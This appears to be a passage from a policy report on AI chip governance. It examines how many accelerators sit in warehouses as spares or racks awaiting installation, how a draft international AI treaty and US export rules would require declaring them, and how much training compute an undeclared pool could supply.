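At least one Amazon team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the incoming racks into data centers. Amazon's spokesperson denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan for installing them and defended storing racks near its sites as normal practice, according to a post on a German discussion site (SecurityDog, 2026, *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*). Both accounts can be true, since one team can lack a forecast while the company has a plan.

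Early receipt also changes who owns an uninstalled rack. According to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it, and suppliers financed it until then. Amazon may now hold some uninstalled racks that suppliers would once have held, so the emails do not prove that the total number of uninstalled racks has grown. A declaration that covered only operators would now include these racks, which it would have missed under the old arrangement.

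The emails give values in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires a price per rack. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, cites an estimate by the bank HSBC of $3 million per GB300 rack and a reported price of $3.7 million to $4 million paid by Apple. Amazon buys far more racks than Apple and probably pays less for each, so the lower price is the better guide. Each rack holds 72 GPUs. The next table shows the number of chips at $3 million and $4 million per rack, compared with 10,000 spares, or 1% of a million-GPU fleet.

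| Expected receipts | Value | Racks | GPUs | Multiple of 10,000 spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $5 billion | 1,250 to 1,670 | 90,000 to 120,000 | 9 to 12 |
| Each month after that | $3 billion | 750 to 1,000 | 54,000 to 72,000 | 5 to 7 |

A separate report supports the conversion. According to OKDiario's *Nvidia will sell 1 million AI chips to Amazon* (2026), Reuters reported in March that NVIDIA expected to sell a million GPUs to Amazon's cloud division by the end of 2027. If the receipts in the emails continued until then, they would total 950,000 to 1.27 million GPUs. The match is rough because the million presumably includes deliveries before August and newer models with different prices.

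All of these figures are for receipts, and not every rack that Amazon receives goes to a warehouse. The number in storage at any time depends on two further quantities:

GPUs in storage = GPUs received per month × share sent to a warehouse × average months spent there.

Neither the share nor the time is public. The next table shows the result for several assumptions, with receipts of 72,000 GPUs a month.

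| Share of racks sent to a warehouse | Stored for 1 month | Stored for 3 months | Stored for 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,200 | 21,600 | 43,200 |
| 25% | 18,000 | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| 50% | 36,000 | 108,000 | 216,000 |

Only one of the nine results is below 10,000. Amazon would match the spare pool of a million-GPU fleet if it left only one rack in seven in a warehouse for a month. That would not be surprising at this pace of buying. If a rack draws about 140 kilowatts, 1,000 new racks need 140 megawatts, and Amazon would have to find that much additional power every month. That is 1% of the 13.9 gigawatts that its data centers have in operation, by the count that 龙 cites.

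### Idle and unsold stock elsewhere

Microsoft, like Amazon, had chips waiting to be installed, or expected to. In November 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was the company's biggest constraint and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He did not say how many.

Other accelerators are further up the supply chain. NVIDIA records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a server assembler that still has to build and ship the machine. A GPU on an assembler's shelf therefore counts as sold even though no operator has it. Epoch AI's totals exclude finished GPUs that NVIDIA has not yet sold. Governments that built a baseline from sales records would need to add chip makers' unsold inventories.

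Some finished servers have no buyer. In November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents had still been high in mid-October, when a B200, another recent NVIDIA GPU, rented for $6.01 an hour, close to the record of $6.11 set in March and 40% above January's low.

The two reports probably describe different problems. Racks waiting for power keep computing capacity off the market, which helps hold rents up, whereas unsold servers and falling rents suggest that sellers misjudged demand. A rack waiting for power usually belongs to a large operator that has a site in mind for it. An unsold server belongs to a manufacturer, distributor or reseller that may not run any AI systems, and nobody knows yet where it will go. A slump in demand would therefore leave more accelerators with companies that might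 not be covered by declaration rules written for data center operators.

### The dispute over the size of the idle stock

Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, argues that most of the GPUs bought for the AI buildout are in inventory and that buyers take years to install them. Much of the evidence concerns Microsoft. Zitron worked with the Guardian and a source familiar with Microsoft's capacity, and found that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. Zitron also calculated from the GPUs in operation that Microsoft had about 2 gigawatts of AI capacity. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips.

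These figures suggest that Microsoft's AI capacity was much smaller than its announcements implied, but they do not measure how many uninstalled chips it held. Estimating that requires comparing the number of chips it bought with the number in use. NVIDIA disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 7 million GPUs of its two latest generations outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for about 21% of NVIDIA's data center revenue, which would mean it received roughly 1.5 million of those GPUs.

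Microsoft probably did not have more GPUs in storage than in use. It had 2.2 million running, so it would have to own more than 4.4 million for most to be idle. To reach that total, it would have had to buy about 2.9 million in the ten months before the Guardian published the investigation in August 2026. That is nearly as many as all the GPUs of the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA's newest at the time, that had shipped outside China by October 2025. This argument is slightly weaker because Microsoft also owns older GPUs, and because Zitron could not confirm that the 2.2 million included those reserved for OpenAI.

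A similar test is possible for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. It also estimates how many were running, assuming a delay of either one or two quarters between sale and operation. The other rows of the next table are extrapolations from Epoch AI's figures for growth in the world's stock.

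| Average delay from sale to operation | Running at the end of 2025 | Sold but not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 18.7 million | 1.3 million (7%) |
| One quarter | 16 million | 4 million (20%) |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 8 million (40%) |
| One year | 6.7 million | 13.3 million (67%) |
| Two years | 1.8 million | 18.2 million (91%) |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the time, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they had at least 3.3 million running, which rules out an average delay of two years. An average delay of one year would leave at most 3.4 million running for everyone else, including Google and Meta, which together owned more than 7 million. That is hard to believe, but these numbers alone don't rule it out.

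Zitron's claim that most GPUs are idle would require an average delay between six months and a year. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. CoreWeave has an interest in looking fast, and it counts from delivery, which leaves out the time chips spend with a server maker. A delay of about three months still seems the most reasonable central assumption for 2025. Zitron was writing nine months later, when the buildout was larger and Amazon had begun to take racks early, so the idle share may have risen since.

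The main challenge to reports of widespread delay is SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). They trace the claim that half is canceled to an estimate that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected in the United States in 2026 were under construction. Using satellite images, they find that the two largest builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast of year-end 2026 capacity changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers build for tenants. They argue that most of the canceled projects were early proposals that nobody should have expected to open in 2026.

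This is better evidence about buildings than counts of press announcements, although SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it is defending. It is much weaker evidence about chips, because a data center can open exactly when SemiAnalysis predicted and still be too late for racks that its owner ordered for an earlier date. A small national average can also hide long delays at individual sites. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running at a New Jersey campus by the end of 2025, but in mid-December it had roughly 25. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a ratio of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the missing 75 megawatts would have run about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Whether Nebius had already received chips for that space is not public.

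Power could also become harder to get. According to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*, the governor of Texas has ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a grid connection, and BloombergNEF estimates that the resulting pause puts about 20% of the US pipeline at risk. Knuhtsen and colleagues published before that order. The order would mainly affect sites that are not yet connected, so it could lengthen the wait for future racks but does not explain the ones Amazon was storing in August.

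Neither side has counted the chips in warehouses. The best available estimate, based on installation delays, is that about 4 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of all those sold, were not yet in service at the end of 2025. Some of these were on trucks, in server factories or in data centers where technicians were still testing them, so fewer were in warehouses.

Spares are far fewer than chips waiting to be installed. With 16 million H100-equivalents running, a 1% reserve would be 160,000, or one twenty-fifth of the number not yet installed. If every operator kept spares at 6.4%, the ratio for an operator that sends whole servers away for repair, the total would be about 1 million. Uninstalled chips would clearly outnumber spares unless installation took only about a month and operators everywhere held very large reserves.

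The gap between chips bought and chips installed has probably widened in 2026. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI computing power to roughly triple again during the year. With the same one-quarter delay, about 12 million H100-equivalents would be waiting to be installed at the end of the year.

### Why a known owner does not mean a known location

*How to Catch a GPU* also takes its count of chips traced to an owner from Epoch AI's data. That count needs two corrections. It is measured in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, as shown in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which lists Google's holdings as 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. The total also covers chips sold rather than chips produced, because it excludes unsold inventory.

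| Category, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Attributed to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.4 million | 17% |
| In facilities that Epoch AI has located | About 3 million | 15% |

The last row overlaps with the others, and the figure for China leaves out smuggled chips.

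Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips without tracking them individually. For NVIDIA's largest customers, it starts with NVIDIA's statements that these companies provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and their capital spending, and converts each company's share into a number of chips. The method works for comparing Microsoft with Meta, but it cannot establish that either company owns a particular rack.

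Epoch AI's estimate of each company's share of NVIDIA's sales is also too coarse to reveal a spare pool. When the evidence on Amazon and Google conflicted, Epoch AI raised Amazon's share by one percentage point and lowered Google's by the same amount. NVIDIA's revenue from AI computing hardware and related products was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. One percent of that would buy about 28,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, nearly three times the 10,000 spares of a million-GPU fleet. An adjustment that is reasonable for Epoch AI's purposes can therefore shift more GPUs between the two companies' estimates than either company probably holds as spares.

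Even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's ownership data does not cover which country chips are in, and Epoch notes that large US companies often build data centers abroad. Ownership can also change while the chips stay where they are. Amazon has been seeking to sell about $8 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a separate investment company and rent them back, according to the Financial Times, as reported by 龙. The chips were reportedly already in use at more than ten data centers in five states. After such a sale, a financial company that had never operated a server would own the chips, but Amazon would still have them.

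The user of a chip is not always its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents separate estimates of chip use for five leading developers. A rack in a warehouse has an owner but no user, so the difference between chips owned and chips used would indicate how much hardware was idle if the usage estimates covered all users, but they cover only those five developers.

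Epoch AI located the 15% by looking for large data centers in permits, company documents and satellite images. More searching would raise that share, since Epoch covered only the largest and most visible sites. But it would still miss chips waiting to be installed, because the best sign of a data center from above is its cooling equipment, and racks in storage don't need any. If a crated rack takes up four square meters including aisles, the 1,000 racks that Amazon might receive in a month would fit in 4,000 square meters, an ordinary size for a warehouse.

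Published company accounts are not much help either, because firms generally record hardware that is not yet in service as construction in progress, together with unfinished buildings. They do not start to depreciate it until they put it to use. An auditor with access to the underlying asset register could separate the hardware from the buildings.

### Spares and new racks in the same warehouse

A rack kept as a replacement and a rack waiting for power can be the same model in the same packaging. Loose boards and single nodes are more likely to be spares, but a vendor or operator may also store them before assembling new racks. The difference is how the owner plans to use the hardware, and those plans can change. If a node fails and no spare is available, a technician can take a node from a rack that is waiting for power. If a new site gets power early, the operator can install racks it had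 kept as spares.

A pool of 10,000 spare GPUs fills 139 racks, while Amazon is projected to receive 750 to 1,000 racks a month. If an operator stored its spares among a few weeks' deliveries, a person counting crates could not tell them from equipment awaiting installation. The same would be true of 139 racks intended for a secret project. If a declaration covered spares but exempted equipment awaiting installation, or the reverse, the operator could avoid declaring chips by putting them in the exempt category.

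Records could distinguish staged racks from spares. A staged rack should have a purchase order, a destination and an installation date, while a spare should be covered by a maintenance plan and eventually matched to a failed part. Time in storage would also help, because staged racks should leave once their site has power, while some spares may sit for years.

Construction delays make that last test less reliable. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would receive capacity at its planned New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect no power there until 2029, because the project lacks a gas pipeline. An operator that had bought racks for such a site could store them for two years and truthfully cite the delay as the reason.

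## What draft agreements and export rules say about stored chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require most stored accelerators to be declared, because it counts the chips in a building whether or not they are running. It would leave out small stocks, even if one company held many such stocks. Proposals based on declaring data centers would miss more stored chips. US export rules cover spare parts when they cross a border but rarely afterward.

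### When a stock of chips becomes a covered cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each party to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a facility declared to the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

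Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are physically co-located, the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or they are networked to work on the same job. Despite the name, the chips don't have to be wired together or running. Boxed chips can therefore qualify, though only through co-location. One of the draft's examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers "residing in the same building".

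The draft calculates computing capacity by adding up the rated performance of each chip, and storage does not change a chip's rating. An operator might argue that an unplugged chip has no "effective" computing capacity, the term used in the definition, but this method of calculation makes that argument weak.

A US executive order from 2023, revoked in January 2025, had a much narrower definition. Companies had to report large computing clusters, but only those in a single data center, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and capable of 10^20 operations per second. On a plain reading, a warehouse of boxed chips of any size would not have counted, because the chips would not have been networked.

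The treaty's definition is also ambiguous, because its only explanation of "co-located" is the example of a single building. Two warehouses on one campus might count together or separately. The definition ignores ownership as well. If three companies each stored one H100 server in the same commercial warehouse, the servers would together form a covered cluster, although no company would have a covered cluster of its own. A company with 20 warehouses, each just under the limit, would also have no covered cluster.

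Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because that many would take about two years to reach the draft treaty's cap on training. Few individuals own that many, since 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. According to the draft's commentary, the limit might have to fall to eight.

### How few current chips cross the line

The memory limit matters more than the speed limit for several recent chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and many of its successors have two or three times as much. The next table uses manufacturers' ratings, with speed measured in 16-bit arithmetic. The last three columns are calculated from those ratings.

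| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit | Smallest covered stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 80 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 141 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | 2,500 | About 280 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
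| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 18 | 41 | 18 |

One eight-GPU server of B200s or MI300Xs is therefore a covered cluster by itself, so an operator could not keep even one in a crate at an undeclared site. A GB300 rack, with 72 GPUs, has about 16 times the memory limit. For current NVIDIA hardware, the exemption for small stocks covers only a few loose boards.

Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illicit training spread over many small sites. Their shorter statements of the rule, in Article V and in an appendix, include only the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If that version applied, an undeclared store could hold six GB300 GPUs instead of four.

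### Six cases

The next table applies the draft to six kinds of stored or spare hardware. The draft does not discuss these cases, so the results are interpretations of its clauses.

| Case | On the register? | Deciding rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spare in a declared cluster | Yes | Co-location | None |
| Pallet of boxed nodes | Yes, if above the limit | Co-location | Meaning of "co-located" |
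| Vendor depot | Yes, if above the limit | Co-location, whoever the owner is | Notice period for shipments |
| Small stocks in many depots | No | Exemption for small stocks | No limit on the owner's total |
| Failed board awaiting repair | Yes, if the stock is above the limit | Broken chips count as functional | Restrictions on reusing parts |
| Staged rack | Tracked as new, then registered | Tracking until installation | No limit on time in storage |

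A hot spare is a simple case because it is in the same building as the rest of the cluster. Each party would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

The register has no entry for whether a chip is installed, spare or awaiting installation. A blank under connections might indicate a boxed chip, but an explicit entry would also let inspectors compare the number of spares with the operator's failure records. The serial numbers in the register would also go out of date quickly. If 9% of accelerators need replacing each year, the operator of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would replace about 2,200 between updates.

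A pallet of boxed nodes stored in the same building as a cluster would be part of that cluster. A pallet in a separate warehouse would itself be a covered cluster if it exceeded the limit, and the warehouse would become a declared facility. Declared clusters are subject to continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used, which seems excessive for a few crates. The technical body could use lighter methods at the warehouse, because the draft lets it adapt verification to the likelihood that a site will be used for AI.

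The same rules would apply to a vendor depot, because Article V covers all clusters within a party's jurisdiction and has no exemption for manufacturers or repair contractors. If each of NVIDIA's 50 or more service centers stocked one B200 server, every center would have to be a declared facility. The technical body could order a party to consolidate its chips if they were in too many places to monitor. Merging depots would save inspectors work, but parts would have to travel farther to many customers, and some customers could no longer get replacements within four hours.

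The clearest gap is for small stocks. Chips outside a covered cluster can stay at undeclared sites as long as nobody brings them together or networks them to reach the limit, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Parties also may not break up a covered cluster to escape the rules. A vendor that has always kept its spare parts in many depots would meet these conditions.

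How much this matters depends on the number of sites. A vendor with four GB300 GPUs at each of 50 depots would have 200 outside the register, a minor omission. Holding 10,000 that way would take 2,500 sites. Few companies could pass off that many sites as repair depots, but a government could spread chips over offices, universities and military bases.

Collecting the chips in one place would violate the treaty, but inspectors would have no list that could show they had moved. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale above one H100-equivalent but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once the clusters are cataloged. Their draft asks only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation. A limit on one owner's total exempt stock would close much of the gap without involving people who own one or two chips.

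The draft counts broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. This removes the discretion a party would have if it declared only working chips. It also means that a failed eight-GPU B200 board is a covered cluster, and a workshop that accepted one for repair would have to be a declared facility.

The rule exists because someone could repair a discarded chip and use it in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to ensure they are destroyed, and that black-market investigators also watch the repair trade. The draft bans salvaging or reselling components from such hardware without express authorization, so a technician might need permission to move a working GPU from a broken server into another one, even though this is a routine way to get a server running again.

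Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from fabrication until they are installed in a declared cluster, so it would cover staged racks waiting for power and new spares still in their boxes. The draft sets no limit on how long either could wait. The treaty's Executive Council could cap annual chip production to prevent stockpiling, but this would not limit how many chips a party keeps in storage. A party could therefore build up a large reserve of racks openly and legally.

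### Fourteen days' notice and four-hour repairs

Parties would have to give the technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within or between countries, and wait for its approval. The clause has no minimum quantity, so on its face it applies to a single replacement GPU leaving a depot. The 14-day notice period is incompatible with NVIDIA's four-hour service and with next-business-day delivery.

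The draft lets a party report an emergency transfer afterward, but only for "safety or security reasons". A stopped training run is expensive but not usually dangerous, so the exception would probably not cover it. The draft does not define "transfer". If moving a part from a shelf to a rack does not count as one, an operator could avoid the delay by storing parts in the same building as the cluster.

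Sending parts away for repair would remain slow. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 9% annual failure rate and a 30-day repair time needs about 800 spares. If the operator had to wait 14 days before each journey, turnaround would rise to 58 days and the cluster would need about 1,520 spares. If the operator gave notice of the return journey during the repair, turnaround would be 44 days and the cluster would need about 1,160. The notice rule would therefore give an honest operator a reason to hold 45% to 90% more cold spares, which would make a surplus harder to recognize.

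The volume of requests would also be a problem. An estimated 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Treating each as one chip, a 9% annual replacement rate means 1.4 million replacements a year. If every replacement involved one delivery and one return, the technical body would receive nearly 8,000 requests a day. At the 1.3% rate estimated from the Solar Open cluster, it would receive about 1,100. It would have to approve most of them in batches or automatically.

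The technical body could fix these problems without a formal amendment, because the draft lets it propose changes to definitions and procedures, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The body could give standing approval for repairs in which the operator records the serial numbers of the failed part and its replacement.

### Chips already in storage when the treaty starts

Article VI covers "newly produced" chips, which presumably means those made after the treaty takes effect. If so, it would not cover servers already in a vendor's warehouse by then. Article V would require each party to locate and register all its covered clusters, including those that belong to vendors and distributors. It would therefore cover this older stock, but only in warehouses that hold more than the limit.

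Finding undeclared chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose checking declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Sales records would omit unsold chips and parts that a manufacturer set aside for its own repair service, so inspectors would also need inventory and production records.

Article V of the draft gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to an appendix, small clusters will probably take much longer to register.

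| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Expected time to register |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |
| 1 | Never |

A repair depot with 50 H100s would fall between the 100-day and two-year estimates. Even the early dates are optimistic for stored chips. According to the appendix, large clusters should be easy to find because of their buildings, electricity use and staff, and personnel would go to major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. A warehouse with 10,000 boxed GPUs would have none of the usual signs of a data center. Unless its owner declared it, inspectors might need as long to find it as to find a much smaller cluster.

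Scher and colleagues recognize that phasing in the rules by size would give states more opportunities to hide chips. Storage adds to that risk because a party could unplug machines from a cluster it had not yet declared and move them to a warehouse. Both the ban on concealment and the notice rule would prohibit this, but inspectors could detect it only if they already knew what the cluster contained.

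### Declaring facilities or tracking chips

Other proposals differ on whether parties should mainly declare data centers, large-scale use of computing power, or the chips themselves.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. Five of them need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. But a warehouse of boxed chips is neither a data center nor a training run, and satellite sensing and energy monitoring would miss it.

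Some of the other methods could detect stored chips indirectly. Inspections of chip factories would show how many chips a country had made, and customs data would show how many it had imported. Wasil and colleagues would treat a surge of imports far beyond the known needs of declared facilities as a sign of a violation. Spare chips make that test less reliable, because an operator could attribute an excess of several percent to repair stock, and a much larger excess to staged racks.

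In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also concentrate on data centers. They include small ones because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites. Inspectors would first check all the hardware in a data center, then recheck small portions after maintenance or on request, and make random visits. Harack and colleagues consider frequent physical inspection of all AI chips infeasible because there are millions of them in the world.

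Rechecking after maintenance would help inspectors track spares, because they would see each replacement as it entered the cluster. They would learn how often the operator used its spares, though not how many it had left. If the operator replaced ten accelerators a month and its supplier had delivered a thousand, inspectors would have good reason to ask about the rest.

Baker and colleagues propose that organizations declare both their ownership and their use of large clusters, meaning the equivalent of thousands of high-end chips. They add up all the chips one organization controls, even if the chips are in many places. A vendor with 5,000 accelerators in 500 depots might therefore have to declare them, whereas the draft treaty could exempt every depot. But if a separate company held the 800 cold spares for a 100,000-accelerator cluster, they would be too few to count as a large cluster.

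Baker and colleagues chose a high threshold to avoid intruding on small users and consumer hardware, and they note that verification by sampling can struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. They also recognize that several small violations could add up to a large one, and suggest lower thresholds for each part of the verification system to address this. For example, a party could combine a few hundred undeclared spares with unreported time on its declared machines.

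Baker and colleagues propose that, in addition to cluster declarations, inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly exempting small users. These checks would cover stored chips as well as installed ones. Baker and colleagues consider a list of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary, and they expect existing chips to be a challenge because the chips' records would have to be reconstructed.

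Scher and Thiergart make the fullest case for tracking chips. They argue that a country could easily hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, because it needs only about 6 megawatts and about 500 data centers already have capacities above 10 megawatts. Hiding a cluster will get easier as chips need less power each year for the same work, and boxed chips are even easier to hide. Data centers are also hard to monitor because most of their electricity goes to other kinds of computing, and some house classified networks, so governments would not want foreigners to visit them. But the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabrication plants for the most advanced ones.

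A system that tracks chips may still leave stored ones undeclared. For existing hardware, Scher and Thiergart would start from self-reports that cover data centers, and their registry would require data center operators to report. A distributor or repair contractor operates no data center, so its stock could be missing from the first count. Only chips made later would be monitored from the factory onward.

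Chips that report their own location would not solve this either. One method that Scher and Thiergart describe estimates a chip's position from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, but a boxed chip cannot respond. It also cannot receive new tracking software until someone turns it on. Remote tracking could help once a hidden spare went into use, if its owner allowed it to connect.

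A rule that requires declaring only data centers therefore leaves the largest gap for stored chips. Requiring owners to declare holdings above a high threshold leaves a smaller gap, mainly for stocks divided among several companies. Tracking each chip from the factory covers both spares and staged racks, but it costs more and does little to account for chips that were already in storage when tracking began. The draft treaty combines declared facilities with chip tracking, and it covers most of those older chips through its co-location rule.

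### What US export rules require

US export rules are the closest thing in force to a system for tracking chips, but they mostly regulate shipments rather than stored chips. The Export Administration Regulations require companies to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. They do not require companies to report chips stored inside the United States, so they do not cover Amazon's warehoused racks.

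The export rules have a long-standing exception for replacement parts. As of 2025, a supplier could send a part without a new license to replace a failed one in lawfully exported equipment. The exchange had to be one for one, and the customer had to destroy the failed part or return it promptly. The exception did not cover parts to be kept abroad as spares, although a supplier could refill a stock of spares that the government had authorized with the original equipment.

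For buyers in countries where exports require a license, these rules in effect fix the stock of spares when the government approves the sale. The license records should show how many spares the buyer was allowed to have, but not whether those parts were still in storage. Individual licenses can add conditions, but the Commerce Department generally keeps their terms confidential, so public records do not show how often licenses limit or track spares.

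Many countries, including most US allies, did not need a license for these chips in 2025, so no such record would exist for their stocks. A broader rule issued in January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world and capped the computing power that many countries could import, counting boxed chips as well as installed ones. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

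*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes inventory logs and twice-yearly reports that come closer to a declaration. They apply to foreign data centers that the US government has approved to receive chips without a license for each shipment. A log of everything an approved buyer has received should include its cold spares. It would probably omit a vendor's parts in a local depot, even if they were kept there for the same data center.

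A similar one-for-one rule could address the treaty's repair problem. If the technical body let operators replace a failed chip immediately whenever they handed it over for repair or supervised destruction, repairs could continue at their normal speed. Each exchange would also leave a record linking a spare to a failure, and operators would need this evidence to justify how many spares they hold.

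## What an undeclared pool of spares could do

If an operator with one million H100-equivalents left 1% of them out of its declaration, 10,000 would be undeclared. Once running, they could exceed the draft treaty's cap on training in about three days. Getting them running is the harder part, because a boxed chip needs a server, a network, power, cooling and staff.

Several companies have fleets larger than that. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, an average of nearly 2.9 million H100-equivalents each.

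### The capacity of a hidden pool

The amount of computation a pool can do is

operations = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × time,

where utilization is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, and 40% is a reasonable utilization for a large training job. Ten thousand H100s would therefore perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days.

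The next table repeats the calculation for other pools from the same fleet. The last row applies the worldwide ratio at the end of 2025, when about one H100-equivalent was waiting to be installed for every four in use.

| Pool, for a fleet of one million | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to pass 10^24 | Time to match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% spares | 4,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.3 days | 154 days |
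| 1% spares | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.9 days | 61 days |
| 5% spares | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 14 hours | 12 days |
| Chips not yet installed | 250,000 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 hours | 2.5 days |

Not all the chips in the last row would be in warehouses. A more cautious figure for staged stock is 18,000 GB300 GPUs, the number Amazon would have in storage if a quarter of its monthly racks waited a month. They are equivalent to about 45,500 H100s, nearly as much compute as the 5% pool.

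*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares several training totals, including the GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The 1% pool would need 111 days to match the total for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 193 days to match the estimate for GPT-5.

These times could be shorter if the chips used 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's cap, which is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. On those assumptions, the 1% pool would pass the cap in 28 hours.

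Passing the cap would violate the treaty but would not by itself produce a leading model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and both are already public. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 170 times the computing power of the 1% pool. But the pool would become more useful as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 chips could do two years from now what 90,000 can do today, although restrictions on research should slow the improvement.

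The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 spares are working and available, which would not be true of an honest operator's reserve. With a 9% annual failure rate and 30-day repairs, a fleet of one million accelerators needs about 7,600 spares. On average, about 7,400 accelerators would be away for repair and their replacements would be running in the declared cluster, leaving only about 200 working spares on the shelf.

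To run the whole reserve in secret, the operator would have to leave about 7,400 places in its declared cluster empty. That is only 0.7% of the fleet, so the operator would lose little capacity, but inspectors could count the empty places. Thousands of working spares in storage and no empty places in the cluster would suggest that the operator had more spares than it needed for current repairs.

### What a boxed chip lacks

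Most data center accelerators are modules made for a particular server design, so a spare module needs a matching server with processors, memory and power supplies. The servers need switches and cables to work as a cluster.

Rahman estimates that complete servers cost 1.64 times as much as their chips, and that a cluster costs 1.23 times as much as its servers. The estimates imply a price of roughly $25,000 per H100, so 10,000 loose chips would cost $250 million. The remaining server parts would cost another $160 million, and the equipment to link the servers about $94 million. A party with only loose chips would therefore have paid for about half of its cluster. It would still need 1,250 servers built for eight GPUs each but supplied without them, an unusual order that might stand out in a server maker's sales records.

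A stored node already has its host server, and a stored rack also has its internal cabling and power distribution, but both would still need a site. Scher and Thiergart give a figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, so a pool of 10,000 would need about 12 megawatts. With cooling and other overheads, a data center uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the site would need nearly 16 megawatts.

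Newer chips need less electricity. The same computing power in GB300s would fit in 55 racks. At 140 kilowatts per rack, they would draw 7.7 megawatts, or about 10 megawatts with overheads.

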